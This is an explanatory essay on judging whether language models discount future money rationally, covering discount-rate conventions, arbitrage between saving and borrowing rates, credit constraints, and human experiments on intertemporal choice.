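# Judging whether language models discount future money rationally, and how the answer depends on interest rates

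## Choices between money now and money later

Economists call a decision intertemporal when its costs and benefits arrive at different times. The simplest case is a choice between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later. Since the 1980s, experimenters have given people such choices to measure how steeply they discount the future, meaning how much less they value a payment because they must wait for it. Researchers now give the same choices to large language models, the AI systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and some have called the models' answers irrational.

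*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) asks a range of leading models to make choices on a user's behalf, including one between 100 dollars today and 106 dollars in a year. Either answer can be reasonable. A user whose savings earn 4 percent does better to wait, while a user with credit card debt at 20 percent does better to take the 100 dollars and pay down the debt. Whether an answer is rational therefore depends partly on the principal, the person or organisation whose money the model is choosing about. The relevant facts include the principal's saving rate (the interest it can earn) and borrowing rate (the interest it must pay on a loan). The interval between those two rates is the market range.

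### From an answer to an annual rate

Suppose a chooser can take 100 dollars today (the sooner option) or 106 dollars in a year (the later option). To compare them, the chooser can convert the later payment into its present value, the sum today that is worth the same. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, the present value of the later payment is 106 / 1.05, or 100.95 dollars, so waiting is better. At 7 percent it is 99.07 dollars, so taking the money now is better. A single choice therefore shows only whether the chooser's discount rate is above or below 6 percent.

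To find the rate, an experimenter varies the later payment until the choice flips. The payment at which the chooser values the two options equally is the indifference amount, and the yearly return at that point is the implied annual rate. If a chooser values 100 dollars now and 106 dollars in a year equally, the discount factor, which is the value today of a dollar due in a year, is 100 / 106, or about 0.943.

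The discount rate expresses the same fact as a percentage, but papers calculate it in different ways. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) sets the factor equal to 1 / (1 + rate), which gives a rate of 6 percent here. *Measuring Time Preferences* (Cohen, Ericson and colleagues, 2019) defines the rate as minus the natural logarithm of the factor, which gives 5.83 percent. It also uses a required rate of return over the whole delay, defined as the natural logarithm of the ratio of the later amount to the sooner one. Someone indifferent between 20 dollars today and 30 dollars in a week has a required rate of return of 40.5 percent per week, which would multiply a sum by about 1.5 billion if compounded for a year.

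Write S for the sooner amount, paid today, L for the indifference amount and t for the delay in years. Three conventions then turn an answer into an annual rate:

- Simple interest, paid only on the original sum: (L / S − 1) / t
- Yearly compounding, where interest itself earns interest from the next year on: (L / S)^(1/t) − 1
- Continuous compounding, where interest joins the sum at every instant: ln(L / S) / t

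The table applies them to a chooser who is indifferent between 100 dollars today and 106 dollars later, for three different delays.

| Delay before the 106 dollars | Simple | Yearly compounding | Continuous compounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 72.0% | 101.2% | 69.9% |
| 1 year | 6.0% | 6.0% | 5.8% |
| 5 years | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

The delay matters far more than the convention. Six extra dollars on 100 is a very high return for waiting a month but a poor one for waiting five years. A chooser who consistently discounts at 6 percent a year, compounded yearly, would give up 100 dollars now for about 100.49 dollars in one month, but would need 133.82 dollars if the wait were five years.

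Unless labeled otherwise, an implied annual rate is the yearly compounded rate, because that is the figure savers see in bank advertising. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau prescribes the same calculation, counted in days, in *Appendix A to Part 1030*. Interest of 30.37 dollars on a 1,000-dollar deposit over 182 days gives a yearly yield of 6.18 percent. Interest of 133.13 dollars on the same deposit over two years gives 6.45 percent, whereas dividing the total by two would give 6.66 percent.

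Over long delays, the compounding convention can reverse the correct answer. In one test, Fish and colleagues told models to follow a stated annual rate, compounded continuously. At 6 percent, 100 dollars now is equivalent to 134.99 dollars in five years, so a model offered 134 dollars in five years should take the 100 dollars now. With yearly compounding, the equivalent is 133.82 dollars, so the model should wait for the 134 dollars.

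Short delays bring a different difficulty, because small differences in money become very large differences in annual rate. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) describes a list of eight choices between 20 cents in four weeks and a sum in one week that falls a cent at a time from 20 cents to 13. Waiting earns nothing in the first choice and about 144 percent a year in the second, where the earlier sum is 19 cents. A model that switches between those two choices could have any implied annual rate from zero to about 144 percent, a range that includes the rates on nearly all ordinary savings accounts and loans.

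### Constant and falling rates

A chooser's implied annual rate need not be the same at every delay. Exponential discounting applies one rate throughout:

value today = amount / (1 + r)^t

Hyperbolic discounting applies a rate that falls as the delay grows. Its commonest form is:

value today = amount / (1 + k × t)

Here k determines how steep the discounting is. When r and k are both 0.06, the two formulas give the same value at one year and different values after that.

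| Delay | 100 dollars, exponential | 100 dollars, hyperbolic | Implied annual rate, hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 99.52 | 99.50 | 6.2% |
| 1 year | 94.34 | 94.34 | 6.0% |
| 5 years | 74.73 | 76.92 | 5.4% |
| 10 years | 55.84 | 62.50 | 4.8% |
| 30 years | 17.41 | 35.71 | 3.5% |

The difference in shape affects whether a chooser sticks to a plan. If the hyperbolic chooser in the table is offered 100 dollars in five years or 105 dollars in six, the later payment is worth slightly more today (77.21 against 76.92), so the chooser plans to wait. Five years later, the choice is between 100 dollars now and 105 in a year. The later payment is then worth only 99.06, so the chooser takes the 100. The exponential chooser chooses the 100 dollars both times. Time consistency means keeping to the same choice as the dates approach, if nothing else has changed. Cohen and colleagues show that,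 among models that add up discounted well-being and weight it only by its distance from the present, only the exponential form guarantees time consistency.

### Nominal and real rates

All these rates are nominal, meaning they aren't adjusted for inflation. A real rate measures growth in purchasing power. In an example from Banco de España's *Nominal and real interest rates*, 100 euros at 5 percent grow to 105 euros while 2 percent inflation raises the price of a 100-euro basket of goods to 102 euros, so the saver gains about 3 percent in real terms. Subtracting inflation from the nominal rate approximates the real rate when rates are low. The exact formula, given in the Czech National Bank's *What are nominal and real interest rates?*, divides 1.05 by 1.02 and subtracts 1, which gives 2.94 percent.

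US consumer prices rose 3.8 percent in the year to October 2026 on the measure the Federal Reserve prefers, according to Xinhua's *U.S. core PCE inflation hits 3-year high in October* (2026). If prices rise as fast over the coming year, 106 dollars will then buy what 102.12 dollars buys now, a real return of 2.1 percent on 100 dollars. The top of the Federal Reserve's benchmark range, 4 percent, would give a real return of 0.2 percent. Waiting therefore earns more than the benchmark rate in both nominal and real terms. Comparing a model's nominal discount rate of 6 percent with a real interest rate makes the model look more impatient than it is. The choice comes before the inflation, so the relevant figure is the inflation the chooser expects.

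### Three things that discounting can mean

Much of the disagreement over rational discounting comes from using one word for three operations.

One task is pricing dated money, which means working out what a promise of 106 dollars in a year is worth today, given the rates at which the model's principal can save and borrow. This takes arithmetic and a judgment of how likely the promise is to be kept. If there is a 5.7 percent chance that the 106 dollars never arrives, the promise has an expected value of just under 100 dollars today, even at an interest rate of zero.

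Another is valuing dated consumption, the goods and services a person uses at a given time. The date of a payment is a poor guide to the date of the consumption it pays for. Cohen and colleagues calculate that, in the standard economic model of saving over a lifetime, a 100-dollar windfall at age 20 raises spending by about 5 dollars a year, or roughly a penny a day. They also describe an experiment by Reuben, Sapienza and Zingales in which participants could take a cheque at once or wait two weeks for a larger one. More than half of those who took the smaller cheque then left it uncashed for over two weeks, so they did not choose it in order to spend the money that day.

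A person can also discount future consumption without being impatient. Someone who expects to be richer next year would enjoy an extra meal out less then than they would now. If equal percentage rises in consumption add equally to well-being, and consumption grows 2 percent a year, extra consumption next year is worth about 2 percent less than the same amount today.

Pure time preference means valuing a benefit less only because it comes later, apart from risk, growing wealth or interest. As Frederick and colleagues explain, the economist Irving Fisher's 1930 framework isolates it by comparing two periods with equal consumption, so that differences in wealth don't affect the comparison. Frederick and colleagues use "time discounting" for caring less about a future consequence for any reason, and "time preference" for preferring well-being sooner rather than later.

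Inferring pure time preference from choices about money requires strong assumptions. Suppose people consume each payment on the day it arrives, have no other income, and gain well-being in proportion to the square root of the sum. Then 106 dollars brings only about 3 percent more well-being than 100, so people who are indifferent between 100 dollars now and 106 dollars in a year have a pure time preference of about 3 percent, half the money rate. If the same people have plenty of other consumption, the implied time preference rises towards 6 percent. Cohen and colleagues surveyed 222 publications on human discounting and found that nearly 90 percent relied on the assumption that people consume money when they receive it. They find this assumption hard to reconcile with evidence on spending. The inference is even weaker for a language model choosing on a user's behalf, because the model will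 not consume the money on any date.

### How a model reveals a choice

Experimenters usually make the model choose between two options and record its choice. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) defends this format by arguing that it separates preference from effort, attention and planning. Because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs, one reply is weak evidence. Fish and colleagues asked each question 20 times and swapped the order of the options in half the runs, in case a model favoured whichever came first. They could then calculate how often the model chose each option. If a model chose to wait for 104 dollars in 2 of 20 runs, for 106 dollars in 10 and for 108 dollars in 19, its indifference amount would be near 106 dollars.

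Studies word the choice differently. Fish and colleagues instruct the model to decide for a user. Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, had the user describe an offer and ask what to choose, so the model gives advice. They varied the amounts and set delays from one hour to ten years. They then used the share of "now" answers to calculate an indifference amount for each delay, expressed as a multiple of the immediate sum. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports the share of "later" answers directly.

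People already act on such advice. Kemp's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* reports a Gallup survey in which 18 percent of US adults who had sought financial guidance in the past year had used AI tools, though only 3 percent of all US adults had a great deal of confidence in AI's financial expertise. Among those who had sought guidance, 21 percent of the financially stressed had used AI, compared with 15 percent of the financially fulfilled. Stressed users are probably more likely to carry expensive debt, so a habit of recommending patience would cost them most. Firms are also moving from giving advice to letting AI act for customers. Fish and colleagues cite the chief executive of Visa on AI agents that buy on a customer's behalf. An agent that applies the wrong discount rate to every invoice or loan loses money each time.

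### A number without a standard

Suppose the runs show that a model switches at 106 dollars, which implies an annual rate of 6 percent for that one prompt. Calling this rate irrational requires a standard, and the studies do not share one. Fish and colleagues aimed to measure behaviour without prescribing a correct level of patience. *Sparks of Rationality* judged most of its models' choices inconsistent with normative discounting because they lacked the expected regular pattern across premiums and delays, but a steady 6 percent and a steady 60 percent would both pass that test. The exponential formula specifies the shape of the discount curve but not the rate, and Paul Samuelson, who introduced it in 1937, expressly denied that it had any connection with welfare. To say that 6 percent is too high or too low, a critic has to compare it with something outside the model's answers, beginning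 with what the principal could otherwise do with the 100 dollars.

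## Why interest rates limit what counts as a rational choice

A person who takes 100 dollars today can put it in a savings account and have more next year, and a person who expects money next year can often borrow against it and spend today. Anyone who can do both can pick the payment that is worth more, then save or borrow to have the money when they want it. Economists call this arbitrage, which means using the gap between an offered rate and a market rate to end up with more money. Where arbitrage is possible, it makes some choices irrational for patient and impatient people alike.

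### Fisher's landowner

The argument goes back to Irving Fisher's *The Theory of Interest* (1930), which describes a landowner who can use a plot for farming, forestry or mining. Farming brings in 450 dollars a year forever. Forestry brings in nothing for two years, then 300 dollars, then 400, then 500 a year forever. Mining brings in 2,000 dollars in the first year and 200 less each year until the mine runs out after ten years. Everyone can borrow or lend any amount at 5 percent. At that rate, the present value of farming is 9,000 dollars, of forestry 8,820 and of mining 9,110, so the owner should mine.

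The owner may prefer a steady income to the uneven one from mining. Fisher argues that the owner should still mine and lend out the early surplus. In the first year the owner spends 455.50 dollars and lends the other 1,544.50. By the time the mine is empty, the loans have built up a fund of 9,110 dollars, which pays 455.50 a year forever at 5 percent. This income is as steady as farming's and 5.50 dollars a year higher. An owner who prefers forestry's slow start and later growth can copy that pattern too, with every payment about 3 percent larger than forestry's.

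The problem therefore splits into two steps, a result now known as the Fisher separation theorem. In their lecture slides, Parks and Zivot describe these as first choosing the investment that maximises wealth, a choice that does not depend on preferences, and then choosing when to consume. Preferences matter only at the second step, so a patient landowner and an impatient one should both choose to mine.

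However, the best use of the land changed when Fisher repeated the calculation at lower interest rates, so they should not mine at every rate. The table gives his values, except those for forestry and mining at 4 percent, which are calculated from the same income streams.

| Interest rate | Farming | Forestry | Mining | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9,000 | 8,820 | 9,110 | Mining |
| 4.5% | 10,000 | 9,920 | 9,280 | Farming |
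| 4% | 11,250 | 11,290 | 9,450 | Forestry |

The land, the incomes and the owner's tastes are the same in every row. A one-percentage-point fall in the interest rate is enough to change the right choice from the use that pays soonest to the use that pays latest.

### Saving at 4 percent and borrowing at 9

Fisher's landowner borrows and lends at a single rate, but most people pay more on a loan than they earn on savings. The economist Jack Hirshleifer concluded in 1958 that present value cannot determine the choice when the two rates differ. Puu and Ruiz (2008), in *Investment decisions reconsidered*, proved that it often can. They calculate the present value of each competing investment under every possible sequence of saving and loan rates. If one investment has the highest present value under every sequence, every investor should prefer it, whatever their income or time preference. If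 the ranking changes between sequences, the choice depends on income and time preference. In one of their examples, an investment returns 50 percent. Everyone should make it when savings earn nothing and loans cost 25 percent, and nobody should when savings earn 75 percent and loans cost 100 percent.

Judging a choice between two dates takes only two valuations, one at the saving rate and one at the borrowing rate. Suppose a principal can save at 4 percent, borrow at 9 percent, and choose between 100 dollars now and a larger sum in a year. The table compares three later offers, first for a principal who wants to spend the money today and then for one who wants to spend it in a year.

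| Later offer | To spend today: take the 100 | To spend today: wait, and borrow against the offer | To spend in a year: take the 100 and save it | To spend in a year: wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 102 | 100.00 | 93.58 | 104.00 | 102.00 |
| 106 | 100.00 | 97.25 | 104.00 | 106.00 |
| 112 | 100.00 | 102.75 | 104.00 | 112.00 |

When the later offer is 102 dollars, both people should take the 100 now. The patient one can save it and have 2 dollars more next year than by waiting. The impatient one gets 100 dollars to spend now, but could borrow only 93.58 dollars if they waited and used the 102 to repay the loan.

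When the later offer is 112 dollars, both people should wait. The impatient person can borrow 100 dollars today at 9 percent interest, repay 109 next year and keep 3. Needing the money now therefore doesn't justify taking the 100 dollars if the person can borrow at that rate.

If the later payment is 106 dollars, the impatient person does better to take the 100 dollars now and the patient person does better to wait, so neither is making a mistake by choosing differently from the other.

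For this principal, the market range is 104 to 109 dollars, or implied annual rates of 4 to 9 percent. A model that switches at 106 dollars is within that range, but one that switches at 115 would turn down 112 dollars, and nothing about the principal's patience could justify that.

The range can be narrower than the two advertised rates suggest, because the threshold for waiting can depend on a person's savings or debts and have little to do with their patience. Someone with plenty of savings doesn't need a loan at 9 percent. They can wait for the 106 dollars, spend 100 from their savings today and give up only 4 dollars of interest, so they should wait for anything above 104. Someone already paying off a loan at 9 percent can use the 100 dollars to reduce it, saving 9 dollars of interest, so they should wait only for more than 109.

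### What the argument assumes

The argument applies to a principal who can save and borrow at the stated rates, is certain of receiving the payment, can make the transactions with negligible trouble, and prefers more money to less.

Access to credit matters most. Fisher noted that a person without access to a free loan market might or might not choose the option with the highest present value. A tenant who needs 100 dollars for today's rent and cannot borrow it may sensibly refuse 112 dollars next year, or even 150. The upper limit of the range then no longer applies, but the lower limit still does if the tenant can save, because 100 dollars saved today would grow to more than 102 dollars next year.

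Doubt about whether the later payment will arrive raises both limits. If there is a 5 percent chance that it never arrives, the offer has to be 109.47 dollars to have an expected value of 104, and 114.74 dollars to have an expected value of 109. Doubt also makes borrowing against the offer risky, because a principal who borrows 100 dollars still owes 109 if the payment never arrives. The rational choice then depends on the principal's attitude to risk as well as on interest rates.

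The fees and time needed to borrow widen the range of discount rates that can be rational, especially for small sums. Suppose someone is choosing between 100 dollars now and a larger sum in a year, and can borrow at 9 percent. If arranging the loan takes 5 dollars' worth of fees and time, counted at the end of the year, then waiting and borrowing is better only if the later offer exceeds 114 dollars. This raises the upper limit from 9 percent to 14 percent, whereas on a choice involving 100,000 dollars, the same 5 dollars would raise it only to 9.005 percent.

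People may not prefer more money when they distrust their own self-control. Cohen and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment by Beshears and co-authors in which people divided 100 dollars between two accounts. To keep money out of their own reach, some put it into an account that restricted withdrawals, even when that account paid 21 percent interest and the unrestricted one paid 22. Someone who expects to waste 100 dollars as soon as it arrives could wait for 102 for the same reason. This reason depends on the person, so a model advising a stranger or handling a company's invoices would need some evidence that it applied.

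### What a choice reveals about impatience

The same argument created a problem for experimenters, who wanted to learn how impatient people are. If participants pick whatever is worth more at market rates, their answers reveal the market rates and nothing about their patience. Cubitt and Read (2005), in *Can intertemporal choice experiments elicit time preferences for consumption?*, a paper that appeared in a journal in 2007, distinguish three ways of handling this:

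- On the straightforward view, the experimenter reads the answer directly as a time preference.
- On the separation view, which follows Fisher, the answer reflects market rates only.
- On the censored data view, the answer reveals a discount rate if it falls inside the market range, and otherwise shows only that the discount rate lies somewhere beyond one of the limits.

Cubitt and Read find none of the three fully satisfactory. Cohen and colleagues explain why the censored data view, which seems a sensible compromise, fails even inside the range. Someone who would rather consume an extra 20 dollars' worth of goods next year than an extra 15 dollars' worth this year might still choose 15 dollars now over 20 dollars next year. She can spend part of the 15 dollars this year and save the rest, whereas a payment next year is harder to spread, since spending any of it early means borrowing. Choosing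 the sooner payment would make her look more impatient than she is.

A reply, *Can Intertemporal Choice Experiments Elicit Time Preferences for Consumption? Yes*, says such cases are possible in theory but reports a direct test that found the preferences needed to cause them empirically implausible. The two sides disagree about how much a choice reveals about someone's patience. Neither position makes it sensible to turn down 112 dollars when a loan costs 9 percent.

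### Whether people choose this way

If people arbitraged, their answers would stay close to the interest rates available to them and would change when those rates changed. The experimenter's wording of the choice would not affect their answers. Researchers have tested all three predictions, with mixed results.

Coller and Williams (1999), in *Eliciting Individual Discount Rates*, suspected that earlier experiments had found very high discount rates partly because participants did not know what returns they were turning down. They told some participants the annual interest rate implied by each pair of payments, and told some the interest rates then available in the market. Each kind of information appeared to lower discount rates. Participants given neither revealed rates of 20 to 25 percent a year, compared with 15 to 17.5 percent for those given both. Answers also varied less from person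 to person when participants had this information.

Information therefore moved people toward what arbitrage requires, but not all the way. Andreoni, Kuhn and Sprenger (2013), in *On Measuring Time Preferences*, point out that even when the experimenters explained the entire arbitrage argument, participants still gave different answers, which did not settle into any reasonable interval between saving and borrowing rates.

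*The stability of measured time preferences* (Krupka and Stephens, 2013) used a survey that repeatedly asked American households the same kind of question while inflation was climbing. According to Cohen and colleagues, the data cover 1,194 people from 1972 to 1974, and the return they required for waiting rose by 35 percentage points. The required return fell for households whose finances improved. Krupka and Stephens conclude that answers to such questions reveal the market interest rate a household faces, and that people had not simply become less patient.

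That reading explains the direction of the change better than its size. Inflation rose by far less than 35 points over those years, so it cannot account for the whole increase unless credit also became much harder to get. Meier and Sprenger observe in *Temporal Stability of Time Preferences* (2015) that the questions were also hypothetical.

Meier and Sprenger's own study used real money and found that answers changed much less over time. At a free tax-preparation centre in 2007 and again in 2008, they asked low-income residents of Boston to choose between 50 dollars later and a smaller amount sooner, ranging from 49 dollars down to 14. One participant in ten received the payment they had chosen in one of the questions. The overall pattern of 1,446 sets of answers was indistinguishable between the two years. Among people who took part both times, the correlation between one year's choices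 and the next was about 0.5. Meier and Sprenger also used tax records to check whether people's answers changed when their income, employment or expected tax refund did. They found no such link, which conflicts with the effect of household finances in the 1970s survey.

A Dutch survey lies somewhere between these results. Hardardottir (2017), in *Long term stability of time preferences*, found that people kept roughly the same rank from most to least patient over many years, while average patience rose and fell with economic growth. The availability of credit could explain the changes in average patience, but growth may affect patience in other ways.

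### Making arbitrage easy

The most direct test, reported in *Arbitrage Or Narrow Bracketing?* (Andreoni, Gravert and colleagues, 2018), removed the usual obstacles. Its participants were 128 students at the University of California, San Diego, who all had accounts at the same bank, which had a branch in the student centre. Every payment was an electronic bank transfer, and payments due that day went through before the students left the room. All but one said they trusted the transfers.

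Each student made 16 decisions, each time choosing one of eight ways to split money between an earlier date and a date four weeks later. Taking everything later always gave $21, while taking everything earlier gave between $16.34 and $21, so the reward for waiting ranged from nothing to 28.5 percent. Some students decided when to receive money from the laboratory and others decided when to pay money to it, with other transfers arranged so that everyone could end up with the same amount. The researchers also varied whether students started with cash from the laboratory or had to draw on their own bank balance.

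An arbitrageur would treat all these versions alike. If waiting earns nothing, they would take all the money early and earn interest on it. If waiting earns more than the market rate, they would take it all late. Splitting the money makes sense only when the offered rate equals the market rate.

When waiting earned nothing, students kept all the money at the earlier date in only 43 percent of choices. The wording made a large difference. When the choice was described as receiving money, 75 percent took all of it early, but when it was described as paying money, only 14 percent put off the whole payment. At the highest rates offered, equivalent to more than 1,700 percent a year, students still split the money in 18 percent of choices.

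Across all 16 decisions, 33 percent of students behaved as an arbitrageur would. The share was 46 percent in the version closest to a standard experiment and 24 percent in the version where students paid from their own funds. Since the students were similar and used the same bank, the gap suggests that some of the apparent arbitrageurs were not thinking about interest rates.

Andreoni and colleagues favour a different explanation, narrow bracketing, in which people treat each choice in isolation, without considering what they could do with the rest of their money. People also do this in choices that don't involve time. Fallucchi and Kaufmann (2021), in *Arbitraging Narrow Bracketers*, tested for it by trying to profit from participants who failed to combine their choices. How people bracketed seemed to depend on the task. When the prices participants faced varied because the sums of money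 differed, 50.3 percent bracketed narrowly and 14.6 percent considered their choices together. When prices varied because of violations of expected utility, the standard theory of choice under risk, the figures were 13.6 and 46.3 percent. In both cases, the rest fitted neither pattern.

An experiment in Kenya is even harder to reconcile with arbitrage. Balakrishnan, Haushofer and Jakiela (2017), in *How soon is now?*, paid participants electronically so that money promised for today could arrive at once. As Andreoni and colleagues report, participants gave extra weight to immediate money, but the effect vanished when the "today" payment came four hours later, a delay too short to earn noticeable bank interest.

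### How the findings conflict

The inflation survey suggests that people's answers change with the rates they face. But the Boston study found that people's answers stayed steady even when their finances changed, and the San Diego students mostly ignored a bank account they could have used immediately.

Differences in study design may explain part of this. Coller and Williams told people what the interest rates were. Andreoni and colleagues made transfers easy, but showed their students only dollar amounts, not the rates they implied. A person who does not know that a choice pays 25 percent for four weeks has no reason to compare it with a bank rate. If so, not knowing the rates is a bigger obstacle than the inconvenience of moving money, but it is not the only one, because answers still varied after a full explanation.

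The size of the decision may matter too. Cohen and colleagues describe work by Busse, Knittel and Zettelmeyer on how car buyers trade off a higher price against lower fuel costs. The returns those buyers required roughly matched the rates people pay on car loans, between 2 and 11 percent for new cars and 6 and 20 percent for used ones. Car buyers often have a loan quote and thousands of dollars at stake, while a student who takes 21 dollars four weeks early gains about 6 cents at a savings rate of 4 percent.

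Because only 6 cents were at stake, some of the students' behaviour also breaks no rule of rational choice. If thinking about the bank account takes more than 6 cents' worth of effort, the assumption of negligible trouble fails and ignoring the account is reasonable. This excuse is weak at the highest rates, where taking all the money early cost more than 4 dollars out of 21. It is weaker still for software, because an agent that mistimes 10,000 payments of 21 dollars by four weeks loses about 640 dollars in interest at 4 percent.

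### Why human behaviour does not set the standard

The arbitrage argument supports two claims. The first is a prediction that people's answers will match market rates, and the San Diego experiment is strong evidence against it. The second is that a principal who can borrow at 9 percent ends up with more money by waiting for 112 dollars than by taking 100 now. The second claim is arithmetic, so it holds even if nobody acts on it. It fails to apply to a particular person only if one of its assumptions is false for them, for instance because they cannot borrow or doubt the payment will come.

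A more serious objection is that people may value receiving money itself, apart from anything they later buy with it. Andreoni and colleagues cite brain-imaging research in which money and rewards such as food activate overlapping areas. Cohen and colleagues accept that a theory in which people care directly about income is coherent, though economists seldom use it. Someone who enjoys being paid might knowingly give up 3 dollars to be paid today, and withdrawing money from their own savings account might not give them the same pleasure.

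A person choosing for themselves can make that defence, but it is much harder to make for a language model choosing on someone else's behalf, because the model does not receive the payment. Unless the principal has said they want early payment for its own sake, the model has no basis for spending their money on it. Coller and Williams's evidence also suggests that many people would not insist on their first answer, since people required lower returns when they knew the rates.

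Matching the human average is therefore different from being rational. The average is also an unstable standard, because Meier and Sprenger note that published estimates of human discount rates range from zero to thousands of percent a year. Large groups of people can make expensive choices even when the stakes are high. Cohen and colleagues describe a study of more than 65,000 people leaving the US military, who chose between a lump sum and a series of annual payments. The annual payments were worth more to anyone who discounted at less than 17 to 20 percent a year, yet 90 percent of enlisted personnel took the lump sum. Some may have wanted to avoid the continuing tie to the reserves that came with the annual payments, and others may have had high-interest debts. Without knowing how many people had such reasons, we cannot assume that the majority chose sensibly.

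Comparing a model with people can show whether it imitates human choices, but not whether it serves its principal. Suppose a model switches to the later option at 116 dollars, an implied annual rate of 16 percent. Its choices would closely resemble those of the informed participants in Coller and Williams's experiment. But it would also turn down 112 dollars, which would cost a principal who saves at 4 percent and borrows at 9 percent at least 3 dollars each time. A model that switches at 105 dollars would look unusually patient beside the same participants, yet all its choices would be permissible for that principal.

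## What interest rates leave open: impatience, credit limits and time preference

Interest rates alone don't determine whether a principal who saves at 4 percent and borrows at 9 should choose 100 dollars now or 106 in a year. If the principal cannot borrow, interest rates determine far fewer choices, because no loan rate sets an upper limit on how steeply the principal can rationally discount. The right answer in such cases depends on how badly the principal needs money at each date. It may also depend on whether a person can reasonably care less about next year's well-being just because it comes later. Economists can calculate the effect of need, but the argument over pure time preference has continued since the nineteenth century without producing an agreed rate.

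### When a person cannot borrow

Suppose a person who has lost work has 10,000 dollars to live on this year and expects 15,000 next year. They have no savings and nobody will lend to them. Assume that equal percentage rises in spending add equally to well-being, and that the person cares about both years equally. An extra 100 dollars now would raise this year's spending by 1 percent, and it would take 150 dollars to do the same next year. The person is therefore indifferent between 100 dollars now and 150 dollars next year, an implied annual rate of 50 percent, even though they have no pure time preference.

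Economists call the rate at which someone would exchange consumption at one date for consumption at another the marginal rate of intertemporal substitution. Under the same assumption about well-being, and for small payments, it is:

later dollars required per dollar now = (1 + pure time preference) × next year's spending / this year's spending

The table applies the formula to a person who cannot borrow and expects to spend 15,000 dollars next year.

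| Spending this year | Pure time preference | Indifference amount for 100 dollars now | Implied annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14,000 | 0% | 107.14 | 7.1% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 150.00 | 50.0% |
| 10,000 | 3% | 154.50 | 54.5% |
| 7,500 | 0% | 200.00 | 100.0% |

Need has a much larger effect than impatience here. A pure time preference of 3 percent adds 4.50 dollars to the indifference amount, while a medical bill that takes 2,500 dollars out of this year's budget adds 50 dollars. If this person followed a model's advice to wait for 112 dollars, they would be worse off by their own judgment.

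If the person can get an expensive loan, the upper limit returns, set by the loan's interest rate. If a lender offered 100 dollars at 40 percent, the person should wait for any payment above 140 dollars rather than take 100 dollars now. A high implied rate is therefore defensible only if the person has no cheaper way to get the money.

### Evidence from households in Mali

Dean and Sautmann (2020), in *Credit Constraints and the Measurement of Time Preferences*, model people who can borrow a little but find each further loan more expensive. As a household's savings run down, the interest rate it effectively faces goes up. The household adjusts its spending until its marginal rate of substitution equals that interest rate, and its answers in an experiment reveal that rate. They prove that this holds for small payments even if nobody arbitrages, as long as people recognise how much a little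 extra money is worth to them now compared with later.

In the simplest example, two people each receive 3 units of income now and 3 later, and can save or borrow at zero interest. One has no pure time preference and spends 3 in each period. The other gives later well-being half the weight and spends 4 now and 2 later. The impatient person has less to spend later, so an extra unit does more good then, which exactly offsets the lower weight. Both people are therefore indifferent between a unit now and a unit later, and an experimenter who saw only their choices between money now and money later could not tell them apart.

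Dean and Sautmann tested the model on 1,013 households in Bamako, Mali, over three weeks in 2012. Each week, the head of the household chose between 300 CFA francs (about 60 US cents) a week later and amounts from 50 to 400 francs immediately. Surveyors paid out one randomly drawn choice at each weekly visit, so a later payment took no extra effort to collect.

On average, participants required about 4.7 francs next week for each franc now. Dean and Sautmann compared each household with itself from week to week and found that an unexpected misfortune, such as a theft or an illness, raised this ratio by about 0.28. An extra 100 dollars from sources largely outside the household's control, such as formal transfers and rent, lowered it by about 0.41. The ratio also fell when households saved more. It rose when they spent more on food and other necessities, which suggests the extra spending met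 urgent needs.

The model predicts these results for people with limited credit. If participants had ignored their finances when answering, or could have borrowed freely at a single rate, a bad week would not have changed their answers. The Boston study described earlier found no such link, but it compared answers a year apart, so it could have missed needs that last only a week or two.

However, the effects are small compared with the average. A hundred dollars was more than three times the median household's weekly income, yet it lowered the ratio only from about 4.7 to 4.3. Dean and Sautmann accept that interest rates cannot plausibly explain such high answers. They suggest that some participants may have doubted that the surveyor would return, or followed a rule of thumb. The savings result is less certain than the others because the survey did not record households' cash holdings, so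 the researchers had to infer changes in savings from income and spending.

Between 7 and 10 percent of participants each week preferred 300 francs next week to 350 now. This choice could make sense for a household with nowhere safe to keep cash, which might lose more than 50 of the 350 francs within a week to theft or requests from relatives, even though it looks like a mistake to someone with a bank account. The lower limit of the market range doesn't apply to such a household either.

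A later experiment in Kenya randomly assigned large cash transfers, which gives better evidence that money itself causes the change. Alem, Loeser and Mahajan (2024), in *Intertemporal Choice Bracketing and the Measurement of Time Preferences*, found that the transfers significantly affected people's choices between sooner and later payments. But the same people did not arbitrage between those choices and an economically equivalent savings product. Alem and colleagues also found evidence that differences in time preference explain why such choices predict saving. People's answers therefore seem to combine need, patience and a failure to consider all their options, and a single implied rate does not show how much each contributes.

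### Discounting money without discounting well-being

A positive discount rate on money is not evidence of impatience, even when the person has all the credit they want. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey calls giving later enjoyments less weight than earlier ones "ethically indefensible" and blames it on a weak imagination. But he also says that anyone who can borrow or lend at a given interest rate must discount money at that rate.

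The table shows three people who can both save and borrow at 4 percent. It uses the same assumption about well-being as before.

| Pure time preference | Growth in spending the person would choose | Indifference amount for 100 dollars now |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0% | 104 |
| 3% | 1.0% | 104 |
| 10% | −5.5% | 104 |

All three should take 100 dollars now over 102 in a year, because saving the 100 dollars at 4 percent would leave them with 2 dollars more. The most patient of them has the most reason to care about that gain. Impatience changes only how their spending grows over time. Discounting money at 4 percent on behalf of any of them is therefore not a sign that a model is impatient, and a model that used a zero rate because it equated patience with not discounting would cost them money.

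### Whether nearness is a reason to care more

The dispute over pure time preference is about discounting future well-being once the effects of interest, need and risk are removed. Callender (2022) observes in *Is Discounting for Tense Rational?* that philosophers commonly regard caring less about the future as irrational, while economists allow it if the discounting is exponential.

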